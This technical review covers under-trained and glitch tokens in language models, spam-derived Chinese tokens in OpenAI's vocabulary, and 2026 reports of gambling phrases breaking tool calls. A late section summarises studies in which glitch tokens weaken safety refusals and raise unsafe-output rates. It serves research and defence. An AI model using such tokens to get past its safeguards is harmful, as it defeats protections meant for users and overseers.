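Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The gradients for their unembeddings are h multiplied by −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. Subtracting these gradients moves the first unembedding toward h and the other two away from it. An ordinary token's unembedding moves toward h whenever that token is the correct answer, and because tokens occur in different contexts, these movements give each one a distinct direction. Tokens missing from the text are never the correct answer, so at every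 step their unembeddings all move away from the same h. After many steps, as Land and Bartolo explain, these unembeddings point in much the same direction, roughly opposite to the average h.

Some models have "tied" embeddings, meaning they use the same numbers for a token's input embedding and its unembedding. In these models, an absent token's input embedding changes at every step too.

### From suspicion to confirmation

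Land and Bartolo built a three-step detection method on this argument. The first step uses only the tokenizer, turning each token into text and tokenizing that text again. If the result differs from the original token, the token is unreachable, usually because of a configuration error. Other tokens contain only some of a character's bytes, so they can't be written as text in a prompt. Land and Bartolo exclude both kinds from the later steps.

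Next, they rank the remaining tokens by how strongly their weights suggest under-training. For a model with separate input embeddings, they use the length of each embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They treat a shorter embedding as stronger evidence that the token is under-trained.

Models with tied embeddings require some reference tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training, such as entries reserved for future use. If t_ref is the set of these tokens and |t_ref| is how many there are, their average unembedding is

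u_ref = (1 / |t_ref|) Σ_{i in t_ref} w_i

The indicator is each token's cosine distance from this average:

C_i = 1 − (w_i · u_ref) / (‖w_i‖ ‖u_ref‖)

Here ‖w_i‖ is the length of w_i. The distance is 0 if w_i points in the same direction as the average and 1 if the two are at right angles, so a value near 0 suggests that the token is under-trained. Land and Bartolo also calculated the straight-line distance, ‖w_i − u_ref‖. They tried versions that first remove what all the embeddings have in common, but these were not consistently better.

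Finally, they take the most suspicious 2 percent and test them with three prompts that should make the token easy to predict. One prompt shows a long series of identical trials in which a device repeats the string. Another asks what the string means, after an example in which the answer begins by repeating the phrase being asked about. The last repeats the string over and over. The model generates three tokens for each prompt, and Land and Bartolo record the highest probability it gives the tested token at any point. If that probability is below 1 percent, they count the token as confirmed.

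They could check the method on OLMo, whose training text is public. The indicators closely followed how often each token had occurred, from never to billions of times. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 most suspicious. The 2 percent cut therefore missed only 16. (The 175 comes from ranking by input embeddings, and the output-based rankings gave between 177 and 179.)

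### What turned up in open models

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested. The table shows some of their results, with shares calculated from their counts.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (Mistral) | 32,000 | 637 | 53 | 0.17% |
| Yi 9B (01.AI) | 64,000 | 1,278 | 245 | 0.38% |
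| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B (Alibaba) | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Command R (Cohere) | 255,029 | 5,012 | 306 | 0.12% |
| Command R+ (Cohere) | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2B (Google) | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

Gemma 2B has about four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as Gemma 7B, and Command R has about four times as many as Command R+, even though each pair shares a vocabulary and a developer. In Qwen1.5, 83 percent of the tested tokens were confirmed, so there are probably many more beyond the 2 percent cutoff.

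Three kinds of under-trained token recur across models. Some are single bytes, such as those with the hexadecimal values F5 to FF, which UTF-8 never uses. Others are fragments left over from merges, such as " TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary, which comes from the username " TheNitromeFan". The third kind is entries that developers reserve for later use and often never train. A token's name doesn't reliably show whether it was trained. Land and Bartolo expected tokens meant for masking out words to be untrained, but often found that they had appeared in the training data, probably in programming guides.

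Some tokens came from a single document. The training text for the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a programming model, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace several long strings of placeholder Latin without spaces to one file that demonstrates how long Java variable names can be. "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German, came from one list of solutions to a word game. Both cases show the same weakness of BPE as the news page with 67 copies of a gambling phrase.

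Many of the under-trained tokens come from languages other than English:

| Language | Token | Model | Meaning or likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Mediabestanden | Llama 2 | "Media files" |
| Czech | Portály | Llama 2 | "Portals" |
| German | müſſen | Gemma | "Must", spelled with the long s of old books |
| Hindi | हिंदीखरीदारी | Gemma | "Hindi" and "shopping" run together |
| Japanese | 稲田大学 | Rakuten 7B | "Waseda University" without its first character |
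| Ukrainian | итися | Llama 3 70B | A verb ending |
| Chinese | 目前尚未由人工引 | Command R | Part of a stock sentence about plants not yet in cultivation |

Land and Bartolo also found rare Korean syllables and archaic Chinese characters in Qwen, and several translations of "stock photos" in Gemma. Apart from a few commercial phrases, these tokens come from scanned books, website boilerplate and pieces of ordinary words. They would be under-trained even without gambling advertisements, so a list of under-trained tokens can't replace a list of polluted ones.

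### Detection by behaviour

Another approach is to test a model on every token and see which ones it gets wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* for seven models with three vocabularies, 182,517 tokens in all. The models had to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length in characters. The researchers counted a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of the three tasks, and they found 7,895 of them.

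Li and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into five categories. The percentages below are for the repetition task.

| Category | Example | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | Llama 2 13B repeats "wurden" as "werden" | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| Incapability | GPT-4 declines to repeat a slur | 1.0% | 0% |
| Hallucinatory completion | GPT-3.5 repeats " davidjl" as "justice" | 0.8% | 15.5% |
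| Question repetition | GPT-3.5 repeats part of the prompt instead of "BundleOrNil" | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Random characters | Mistral 7B answers a string of punctuation with carets | 72.4% | 29.7% |

Some of these failures were not caused by under-training. GPT-4 declined to repeat the slur because of its safety training, and "wurden" is one of the most common verb forms in German. Li and colleagues also found that glitch tokens made up more than 2 percent of the text in three popular collections of chatbot training data, so they cannot all be rare.

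They also sorted the tokens themselves into five types: joined words, meaningless strings of letters, punctuation, mixtures of letters and punctuation, and tokens with characters outside the basic English set. The last type made up 46 percent of glitch tokens in Llama 2 7B Chat but only 8 percent in GPT-4. These percentages don't measure the share of foreign-language tokens, because a German word like "wurden" needs no special characters.

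Testing a whole vocabulary took about six hours per model on average, so Li and colleagues developed a faster method called GlitchHunter. They had noticed that glitch tokens lie close together in embedding space. GlitchHunter links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the network into clusters and tests 5 percent of the tokens in each. It keeps the clusters where enough of the tested tokens fail, and repeats the process until it eliminates no more tokens.

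This cut the average time to 73 minutes. About 99 percent of the tokens that GlitchHunter reported were real glitch tokens by the three-task definition, but it found only 63 percent of all such tokens. The 63 percent figure may be too low, because picking half the vocabulary at random found only 39 percent of the glitch tokens in the same evaluation, instead of the expected 50 percent or so.

Li and colleagues used GlitchHunter to find nearly 1,500 glitch tokens in Llama 2 7B Chat, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens in Llama 2 7B. Most of that gap must come from the definitions. Land and Bartolo looked for tokens that a model almost never produces, while Li and colleagues included any token that the model misspelled or whose letters it miscounted. Models find spelling and counting letters hard even with familiar words because they process a token as a single item.

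Newer work has the same problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on the three tasks with every token in the vocabulary. They classed 17.17 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's tokens and 11.86 percent of Qwen3.8 27B's as glitch tokens. The first figure is about 40 times the share that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size. A count of glitch tokens is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

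The repetition task alone still works as a quick check. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison describes how someone asked DeepSeek's models to repeat one token at a time and found that they mistook " Nameeee" for emoji or a mathematical expression. A more elaborate method, GlitchMiner, looks for tokens that make the model's prediction of the next token very uncertain. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), it uses gradients to guide a local search for these tokens instead of testing the whole vocabulary.

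*MUTANT* (2025) applies Land and Bartolo's idea to compare a new tokenizer for Indian languages with ordinary BPE, using a small model for each. The first 90 percent of the two vocabularies was the same. For the last 10 percent, the new tokenizer added sequences of several words, while the other continued adding words and word pieces. The developers added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training text to both vocabularies, averaged their embeddings and looked for real tokens close to that average. The tokenizer with word sequences had far fewer such tokens. Long phrases can be better trained than the rare fragments they replace if the phrases come from text the model also trains on.

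### The spam tokens in gpt-oss

Because gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b share GPT-4o's vocabulary, researchers can use them to examine the weights of the Chinese spam tokens directly. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both versions add tokens for formatting chats, which brings the vocabulary to 201,088 entries.

Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the length of every input embedding. About 936 tokens formed a separate group with very short embeddings, around 2 in length. These were reserved tokens, stray bytes (including F5 to FF) and one odd byte sequence. Several of the Chinese spam phrases, along with words in Abkhaz, Armenian and Thai, had some of the longest embeddings of all tokens with non-English characters, and none of the spam phrases were in the short group.

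If the spam tokens had been absent from training, their embeddings should resemble those of the reserved tokens. Instead they are long, which suggests that the model saw the tokens at least occasionally. A commenter on Finke's post objected that many factors affect an embedding's length, and that the argument assumes separate input and output embeddings. They are separate in this model. Each embedding has 2,880 numbers, so one set for 201,088 tokens takes about 579 million, and OpenAI's model card lists 1.16 billion for embeddings and unembeddings together, which is enough for two sets. OpenAI's description of the training does not mention weight decay.

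Finke also took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked several gpt-oss and GPT-5 models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. All of the models recognized 毛片免费观看 ("watch pornographic films for free") at least some of the time, but they failed to recognize many of the others. A long embedding therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned what the token means.

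Tokens that the models recognized tended to have more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code (rank correlation 0.448). Some of the GitHub pages were spam, and others were lists of phrases for content filters to block. The models might have learned some of these phrases from the lists, although phrases that are common on GitHub may be common everywhere.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, looked at the other side of gpt-oss-120b, its unembeddings. The method uses singular value decomposition, which breaks the whole table of unembeddings down into independent directions. Each direction k has a strength S_k, and each token v has a value U_vk for how much that direction contributes to it. The token's score is

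WPS(v) = Σ_k S_k |U_vk|

Each product S_k × U_vk is the token's coordinate along direction k. The score adds the absolute values of these coordinates, so it is in effect another measure of the unembedding's length.

The average score was 9.95. Reserved tokens had the lowest scores, about 0.63. A dense cluster of Chinese gambling and lottery phrases scored about 0.87, so these spam tokens look almost untrained at the output. They are also close to the reserved tokens by the distance measure that Land and Bartolo used, because a token with a score of 0.87 can be at most 1.5 away from one with a score of 0.63.

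Miyashita set the cutoff at 4.07, two standard deviations below the average. This flagged 9,819 tokens, or 4.88 percent of the vocabulary. Miyashita has not checked this rule of thumb against the models' behaviour, and some flagged tokens may just be rare. But the gambling phrases are so far below the cutoff that its exact value makes no difference for them.

Finke's and Miyashita's results seem to conflict, because nearly every token in pretraining text serves both as an input and as the correct answer at the position before it. A few occurrences in the training text could explain both results. Each occurrence changes the token's input embedding, which may then stay unchanged until the next one. Land and Bartolo found that the software behind GPT-NeoX applies weight decay only to weights involved in the current step, which would protect the input embeddings of absent tokens but not their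 unembeddings. The unembeddings would keep shrinking and moving away from h between occurrences. Neither Finke nor Miyashita tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the spam tokens having longer embeddings than ordinary words.

On this reading, the gambling phrases appeared in gpt-oss's training input, but the model rarely had to predict them. This fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' assumption that such phrases were widespread in the pretraining text of OpenAI's models. But gpt-oss may be unusual. OpenAI says it focused the model's training text on science, coding and general knowledge, and filtered it for harmful content. GPT-4o and its successors could have been trained on much more spam.

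### Rare words and learned spam

Miyashita's analysis of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, shows how tokens can be under-trained for reasons unrelated to spam. Among the lowest-scoring tokens were Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". Words this common would almost certainly appear in the training text if it contained any real amount of Thai. More likely, the tokenizer never produces these tokens because it always splits the words into smaller pieces. Land and Bartolo call such tokens unreachable.

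The same model also seems to have learned some objectionable words. Miyashita found words too offensive to print in several of the strongest directions of its unembeddings, both before and after post-training, and concluded that they were over-represented in the pretraining text, which would make them heavily trained rather than under-trained.

The inference is uncertain, though. In Gemma 2, Miyashita found a very tight cluster of words spelled with the long s and concluded that Google had trained the model on many old books. But Land and Bartolo had already listed such words as under-trained in the first Gemma models, which use the same vocabulary. Tokens that hardly ever appear in training should also form a tight cluster, according to the gradient argument.

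### Closed models

Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the embeddings of GPT-4o or GPT-5, which share a vocabulary with gpt-oss but not necessarily its weights. Land and Bartolo tested closed models by prompting them instead. Their prompt gave the model a piece of code with a list of "passwords" containing suspect tokens, and asked it to put the passwords on separate lines without any changes.

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, "Fishing for Magikarp" took candidate tokens from open models with related vocabularies. OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o failed to copy many of them. For Claude 2.1, the paper searched Anthropic's published tokenizer for long tokens contained in even longer ones, and confirmed that some were problematic. None of these affected Claude 3, which has a different tokenizer.

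In the GPT-4o family, the problem tokens included 頃, a character that seemed to make the model stop writing, and several phrases from Chinese advertisements, such as " 天天中彩票APP". A model's failure to copy a phrase does not show whether it never saw the phrase in training or saw it only on spam pages.

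## Tests of how models handle polluted tokens

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested how well ten OpenAI models understand polluted Chinese tokens. Nine use o200k_base, and the tenth, GPT-4 Turbo, uses the older cl100k_base, which has no polluted tokens. The models received polluted and normal tokens one at a time, with instructions in Chinese, and performed two tasks.

In one task, the models explained what the token means. DeepSeek-V3, whose vocabulary doesn't have GPT-4o's polluted tokens, judged the explanations and accepted only those that fully matched the meaning. In the other task, the models repeated the token after seeing one worked example, and an answer counted only if every character was right. The table shows the percentage of tokens each model got right.

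| Model | Explains normal | Explains polluted | Repeats normal | Repeats polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.8 | 31.2 | 91.0 | 35.4 |
| o1-mini | 85.6 | 28.9 | 94.3 | 46.7 |
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 30.7 | 89.6 | 33.1 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
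| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.6 | 34.5 | 94.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 86.3 | 33.7 | 92.9 | 46.0 |

All nine models with the polluted vocabulary did much worse on polluted tokens. The three full-size models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, explained 44 to 48 percent of them, and the smaller models explained 29 to 40 percent. The models whose names begin with "o" write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This gave them no clear advantage over other small models, because reasoning can't recover a phrase that the model failed to read.

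The averages probably understate the problem for real advertisements, because the polluted tokens include everyday phrases like "watch online" that a model should handle easily. Unlike the repetition scores, the explanation scores also depend on the judge, which might accept the literal "green grass" as the meaning of 青青草.

### How much of the drop comes from the token

GPT-4 Turbo can serve as a control because its tokenizer splits the same phrases into smaller tokens. Its score for explaining polluted phrases was still 13.9 percentage points lower than its score for normal ones. This drop must come from the phrases themselves, many of which are slang, site names or fragments that are hard to explain.

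GPT-4o's score dropped by 44.3 points. If the difficulty of the phrases accounts for the same 13.9 points, then receiving each phrase as a single token accounts for the other 30.4, about two thirds of the drop. On the repetition task, GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes with either kind of phrase, so by the same reasoning GPT-4o's entire 41.8-point drop comes from the tokens.

The calculation assumes that the two models differ only in how they split text into tokens, but they also differ in training data and post-training, and perhaps in size. If OpenAI removed more gambling text from GPT-4o's training data, GPT-4o would know less about betting sites even if their names were split into several tokens, and the calculation would wrongly attribute this to the tokens. This objection applies less to the repetition result, because copying five characters requires no knowledge of betting sites, and it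 is hard to see why a newer model would otherwise get worse at it.

### The same phrase cut in two ways

A better control is to give the same model a phrase both whole and in pieces. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Problematic Tokens* with 166 Chinese tokens from o200k_base, taking 20 of each length from two to nine characters and six longer ones. They split each token into words with jieba, a standard Chinese word segmenter, which turned 微信公众号天天中彩票 ("WeChat official account: win the lottery every day") into six short words, for example. GPT-4o and GPT-4 then had to write one sentence using the whole token and another using the separate words. Human raters scored the sentences from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (correct and relevant) without knowing which model had written them.

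The counts below are out of 166, and the scores are converted from published percentages.

| Model and input | Sentence contains the token or its words | Score of 5 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole token | 75 | 69 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, separate words | 139 | 123 | 1 |
| GPT-4, whole token | 134 | 126 | 4 |
| GPT-4, separate words | 151 | 125 | 1 |

Splitting the tokens raised GPT-4o's number of top scores from 69 to 123, almost the same as GPT-4's. GPT-4's number didn't change, because its tokenizer already splits most of these phrases. GPT-4o can therefore handle the words in these phrases, and the long tokens cause its trouble. The two tasks aren't quite the same, since a list of words gives the model more freedom than a fixed phrase, but that freedom would have raised GPT-4's number too.

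This experiment is weaker evidence about spam specifically, because Yang and colleagues chose tokens by length. GPT-4o fell behind on tokens of about six characters or more, most of which are advertisements. Testing whether spam matters apart from length would require a group of long but ordinary tokens, such as "socialism with Chinese characteristics". The paper's abstract also mentions problems in Korean, but all the tokens tested were Chinese.

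Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o explain and translate each token five times, with its randomness setting at zero. GPT-4 judged 51 percent of the explanations correct and 69 percent consistent. GPT-4o sometimes gave the same wrong answer every time, so asking a model again is a poor way to catch these errors.

Splitting a phrase into unusual pieces could itself confuse a model, which would make this kind of comparison misleading. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Broken Tokens?* by giving models ordinary tasks with the text split in unfamiliar ways. For instance, the word "cat" with its leading space can be a single token, or it can be split into a space and "cat", or into a space, "c" and "at". Models trained to follow instructions kept most of their performance, so unfamiliar splits are usually a minor handicap.

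### Other tokens that fail when read whole

How text is split into tokens can also cause errors unrelated to spam. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied tokens that begin or end partway through a character. Such a token needs a neighbour to supply the missing bytes, and in normal text it has only a few possible neighbours. Jang and colleagues paired these tokens with others that complete a valid character but would hardly ever appear next to them. Models often misread the resulting phrases, but did so far less when the same phrases were split differently. A token that a model handles well in its usual contexts can therefore still cause errors in an unfamiliar combination.

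Tang and colleagues' GlitchPatch study made a similar comparison with recent models. In one example, a model mistakes "fortawesome", a name connected with a library of web icons, for a game about building forts, but gives a relevant answer when the same letters are encoded as different tokens. The study tested 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models. Replacing them with other tokens that spell the same text raised the share of relevant answers to questions about such names from 43.7 to 69.3 percent, and the success rate for copying a whole sentence from 39.5 to 65.7 percent. The models included Qwen3.8 27B and a version of Gemma 4, so newer models still have the general problem, although the tokens were not chosen for being spam.

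The same study suggests that the problem rarely matters in ordinary use. Only 1.9 percent of the questions in four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming contained a glitch token. GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 489 cases across ten models, and this changed whether the answer was right in only seven cases. Most of the other experiments ask the model to explain or repeat the strange phrase. A phrase that merely appears in a longer text may do little harm.

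### Which languages the DeepSeek test covered

The repetition test of DeepSeek-V3 that Willison described in January 2025 covered only 70,698 of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. The original post, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, explains that its author filtered out many Chinese tokens because they looked like gibberish in the raw vocabulary file. The test therefore provides no evidence about Chinese spam, although Zhang and colleagues found very little of it in DeepSeek's vocabulary.

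The author estimated that about a hundred of the odd tokens were non-English. Most of these were in Cebuano or other regional languages of the Philippines. One was "kasarangang", Cebuano for "moderate", which the model tended to replace with other words beginning with K, or with "temperature" or "°C". According to the author, this is because the Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word when describing temperatures. These words could have entered the vocabulary through repetitive encyclopedia articles, much as gambling phrases entered OpenAI's through repetitive advertisements.

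The model treated other tokens, including "referentziak" and "Kapunoang", more like blanks. It replaced them with a word that fit the context or a copy of the previous word, or left them out. The author suspects that these tokens hardly ever appeared in the training text. "Kasarangang", by contrast, seems to have kept some of its meaning, even though the model can't reliably write it.

The test probably missed some tokens because it put quotation marks around each one. A commenter pointed out that the tokenizer treats "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" as one token on its own but splits it into several directly after a quotation mark. Tests of Chinese spam tokens can have the same problem because some of the longest ones begin with a space or an underscore. A researcher who omits that first character, or types the phrase right after a quotation mark, may test different tokens from the ones intended.

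### Models released since the 2025 tests

Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-5, although it has the same vocabulary as GPT-4o. Finke's translation test of GPT-5 and gpt-oss models is the closest thing to a repeat of their experiment. Finke did not include a matching set of normal tokens or ask the models for exact copies, so the results can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's scores.

Only scattered reports exist for models from 2026. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The GPT-6 report describes an endless loop of repeated tokens. Such loops can have causes other than a badly trained token, and the report does not show whether GPT-6 can read Chinese gambling phrases.

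### Was the spam in the training text?

One of two competing explanations for why GPT-4o fails on these tokens is that OpenAI removed the spam after building the vocabulary but before pretraining, so the model never learned the tokens. Yang and colleagues favour a version of this. A commenter at Language Log expected such a mismatch to make the model less efficient in the affected languages, but not to make its answers more biased. The experiments show that a user who types one of these phrases may also get a wrong answer.

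Zhang and colleagues suggest that the spam was in the pretraining text but missing from post-training, and that the model therefore learned which advertisements appear together but not how to discuss them in a conversation.

If the spam was removed, the model should treat a polluted token like a blank, either guessing from the context or ignoring it, with no particular tendency to answer with other advertisements. If the spam stayed in, the wrong answers should often be about gambling or pornography, and the model should be able to continue a typical spam page. It might also produce spam phrases unprompted. Both explanations predict that splitting a phrase into familiar words will help, so Yang and colleagues' main result doesn't show which is correct.

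GPT-4o's wrong answers are mixed evidence on whether it had learned anything about the WeChat lottery phrase. When Yang and colleagues asked for a sentence using the phrase, it wrote that "we" had learned how to use new vocabulary. The model seems to have processed the request to use a word without identifying the word, as if the token were blank. But when they asked what the phrase means, it explained a different one, a slang term for faking payments on WeChat, which is much closer to the topic of online scams. The model could have guessed this from the part about WeChat if the tokenizer split the phrase in two.

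Zhang and colleagues report that polluted tokens tend to bring out related polluted tokens. This would support their explanation, but they don't count how often it happens. Their other evidence, the spam-filled news page from mC4, shows that advertisements appear side by side in a public web collection, but not that OpenAI trained on such pages.

Their explanation also doesn't fully account for the repetition results. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, so many ordinary words must be rare or absent in it, but GPT-4o still repeated 96 percent of normal Chinese tokens. Absence from post-training can't by itself explain why it repeated only 54 percent of the polluted ones. The model may also have seen the polluted tokens too rarely in pretraining, or only in lists of advertisements, where distinguishing them would have done little to improve its predictions.

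Complete removal of the spam doesn't fit perfectly either, since GPT-4o repeated more than half of the polluted tokens and explained 44 percent, though some of these are everyday phrases that would survive any spam filter. The weights of gpt-oss suggest that the model saw the spam phrases occasionally but rarely had to predict them, which also fits partial removal. Partial filtering would explain most of these results. OpenAI may have removed most of the spam but not all of it, so that the model learned some phrases well, picked up loose associations for others, and learned nothing about the rest.

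Researchers could test this on gpt-oss by giving it the beginning of a real spam page and measuring the probability it assigns to the polluted token that comes next. A high probability would show that the model had learned the phrase from similar text, even if it couldn't explain the phrase. A low probability would be harder to interpret, because later training might have suppressed the phrase.

### What is known about refusals

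MIT Technology Review reported in 2024 that spam-derived tokens could, in rare cases, lead a model to give answers that its developer's rules forbid. A follow-up article quoted by Language Log also listed "misuse" among the problems the polluted vocabulary could worsen. No controlled study has measured these effects for spam-derived tokens. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested whether models understand the tokens, but not whether they refuse harmful requests.

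Poor understanding can look like a change in safety. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rank the four sentences written for each token by privacy and security. The sentences that GPT-4o wrote from whole tokens ranked first for 60 percent of the tokens, compared with 12 percent for those it wrote from the separate words. They suggest that the whole-token sentences ranked so well because they were often off topic. A sentence about learning vocabulary raises fewer concerns than one promoting a lottery account, even though the model was no more careful.

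The same confusion could make a model look less safe than it is. A model that answers a harmful request with nonsense has not refused, but it has not helped anyone do harm either. A study that counts every non-refusal as a failure would treat the nonsense as compliance, while one that checks for dangerous content would count it as safe. A useful test has to separate refusals, irrelevant or garbled answers, and answers that help with the request. Only the last kind should count toward the harmful-answer rate.

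The evidence is stronger for glitch tokens in general. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that glitch tokens can weaken safeguards, and that changing the tokens' embeddings cut the average rate of unsafe output from 96.36 to 2.87 percent.

GlitchPatch includes a comparison closer to the one needed here. Tang and colleagues gave each of three models 1,000 harmful requests, each containing a randomly chosen glitch token. They then replaced the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, where they had found a suitable substitute. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human raters on 93 of a sample of 100.

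| Model | Unsafe output with the glitch token | Unsafe output after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 6.1% |

Because the wording stayed the same, the difference must come from how the text was split into tokens. This makes it plausible that a badly learned token can interfere with a model's refusals. But the study didn't report results for the same requests without the added text, so it doesn't show how much the glitch tokens raised the rate. The starting rate of 23.4 percent is also far below the 96.36 percent in the earlier study, which suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the models, tokens and requests used.

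These results may not apply to Chinese spam tokens. The study chose its glitch tokens at random from all those that failed at least one of the repetition, spelling and length tests, so some of them had only led a model to miscount letters. None of the three models uses o200k_base, which contains most of the known gambling and pornography tokens. Repeating the comparison on gpt-oss with those tokens, and with ordinary Chinese tokens of the same length, would test the claim about spam directly.

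## Gambling advertisements in the output of OpenAI's models in 2026

In the experiments described so far, researchers put polluted or under-trained tokens into a prompt to see how a model handled them. In 2026, OpenAI's models began writing gambling phrases in conversations that had nothing to do with gambling. Most of the evidence comes from complaints on OpenAI's developer forum, most of which involve tool calls. A tool call is a message in a fixed format that asks the surrounding software to do something, such as run a command or update a record. If the model gets the format wrong, the software may treat the message as ordinary text and do nothing.

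### The first reports

The earliest dated case is from January 23. In *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens*, a developer describes a telephone assistant that ran on GPT-5.2. Its English instructions gave the model one command for speaking to the caller and another for storing facts. The model correctly stored a caller's phone number and then added 乐盈, apparently the name of a betting site.

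The developer had set the model's randomness to zero, which makes it choose the highest-scoring token at each step. The model therefore scored the stray characters above every alternative at that point in the text, including the marker that would have ended the message. Random selection of improbable tokens does not explain them.

Other additions after valid commands included 开元棋牌 (a gambling brand) and 软件合法吗 ("is the software legal"), as well as Thai, Georgian and Armenian text, fragments of program code, and two Unicode code points with no assigned character. The developer noted that only some of these additions were polluted Chinese tokens.

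A second copy of GPT-5.2, which graded the assistant's transcripts, also failed. It labelled the mistake "#outputCooruptions#", began to describe the stray output, and then endlessly repeated the vertical tab, an invisible layout character. The developer never saw the assistant make its mistake when it ran on GPT-4.1.

In *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*, Pinheiro (2026) dates the first report of such phrases in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to January 27. Ryan_Rosztoczy1, in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, wrote in English that the phrases had appeared in both messages and code. Ryan_Rosztoczy1 noticed them only because OpenAI had flagged one of the responses, and then found more in a file that Codex had edited. Both times, Codex was using its tool for changing files. The saved output contains several versions of 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every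 day"), as well as a phrase advertising pornographic video and the Thai words for "free money". Most of them appear between the tool's name and the word "json", the data format for the tool's instructions.

In February, another developer asked *Is ChatGPT hacked?* after GPT-5.2-chat-latest, the version of GPT-5.2 tuned for conversation, failed to call a tool for creating hypotheses. The model wrote the tool's name eight times, each time followed by one or more stray phrases, most of them gambling advertisements. The phrases eventually stopped, but the model kept repeating the opening of the call until the developer, who had to pay for the output, restarted the server.

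GPT-5.4 later did the same in an insurance system already serving customers. According to *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, the model printed its calls to the tool for updating a patient's insurance instead of making them. The text included the insurer's name, two lottery advertisements and a Thai phrase about receiving money. It also had a misplaced comma that strict JSON doesn't allow, so the call might have failed even without the advertisements. The fault had started the week before, with no change to the company's software. A second company replied that its clients were affected too and that its workaround was unstable.

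*Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* describes a milder version of the problem in scheduled Codex tasks. The tasks ran correctly, but their otherwise normal progress reports ended with what looked like internal scheduling data, followed by 久久 ("a long time", a common element in the names of pornographic sites) or 天天彩票 ("daily lottery").

### A failed call, piece by piece

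On February 20, a developer who works mainly in Japanese added a full log to the thread that Ryan_Rosztoczy1 had started. GPT-5.3-Codex, set to its highest reasoning level, was helping to design a feature that converts formatted text for Slack, a workplace messaging service. It presented a test plan in Japanese, asked whether the plan was acceptable, and then continued in the same message with the text in the table below.

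The right-hand column follows the chat format that OpenAI published with gpt-oss, and the log closely resembles that format. A tool call in this format specifies the sender, the tool, a channel called "commentary" and the data format, separated by special markers. Each marker is a single token that the software recognizes and users normally don't see.

| What the model wrote | Meaning | What the format calls for |
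|---|---|---|
| このテスト方針で問題ないですか? | "Is this test plan all right?" | The end of the answer, then a marker |
| +#+#+#+#+#+ | None | Markers that close one message and open the next |
| "assistant" and the tool name exec_command | A request to run a command | The same |
| մեկնաբանություն | Armenian for "commentary" | The channel name "commentary" |
| 天天中彩票不能 | "Win the lottery every day", then "cannot" | A marker announcing the data format |
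| json | The data format | The same, then a marker |
| date +%F, with a folder name | A command that prints today's date | The same, then a marker that ends the call |

The software recorded all of this as the final answer, marked the task complete a millisecond later, and never ran the command. The loss was trivial because the command would only have printed the date, but the same failure would also have stopped an important command.

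The Armenian word fits the meaning of the text but is in the wrong language. Ryan_Rosztoczy1's output contains a similar error, in which a Telugu word for "comment" is followed by the English letters "ary" to make "commentary". In both cases the model seems to have represented the right meaning but produced an odd token for it. The lottery phrase is unrelated to the text around it and appears where a marker should be.

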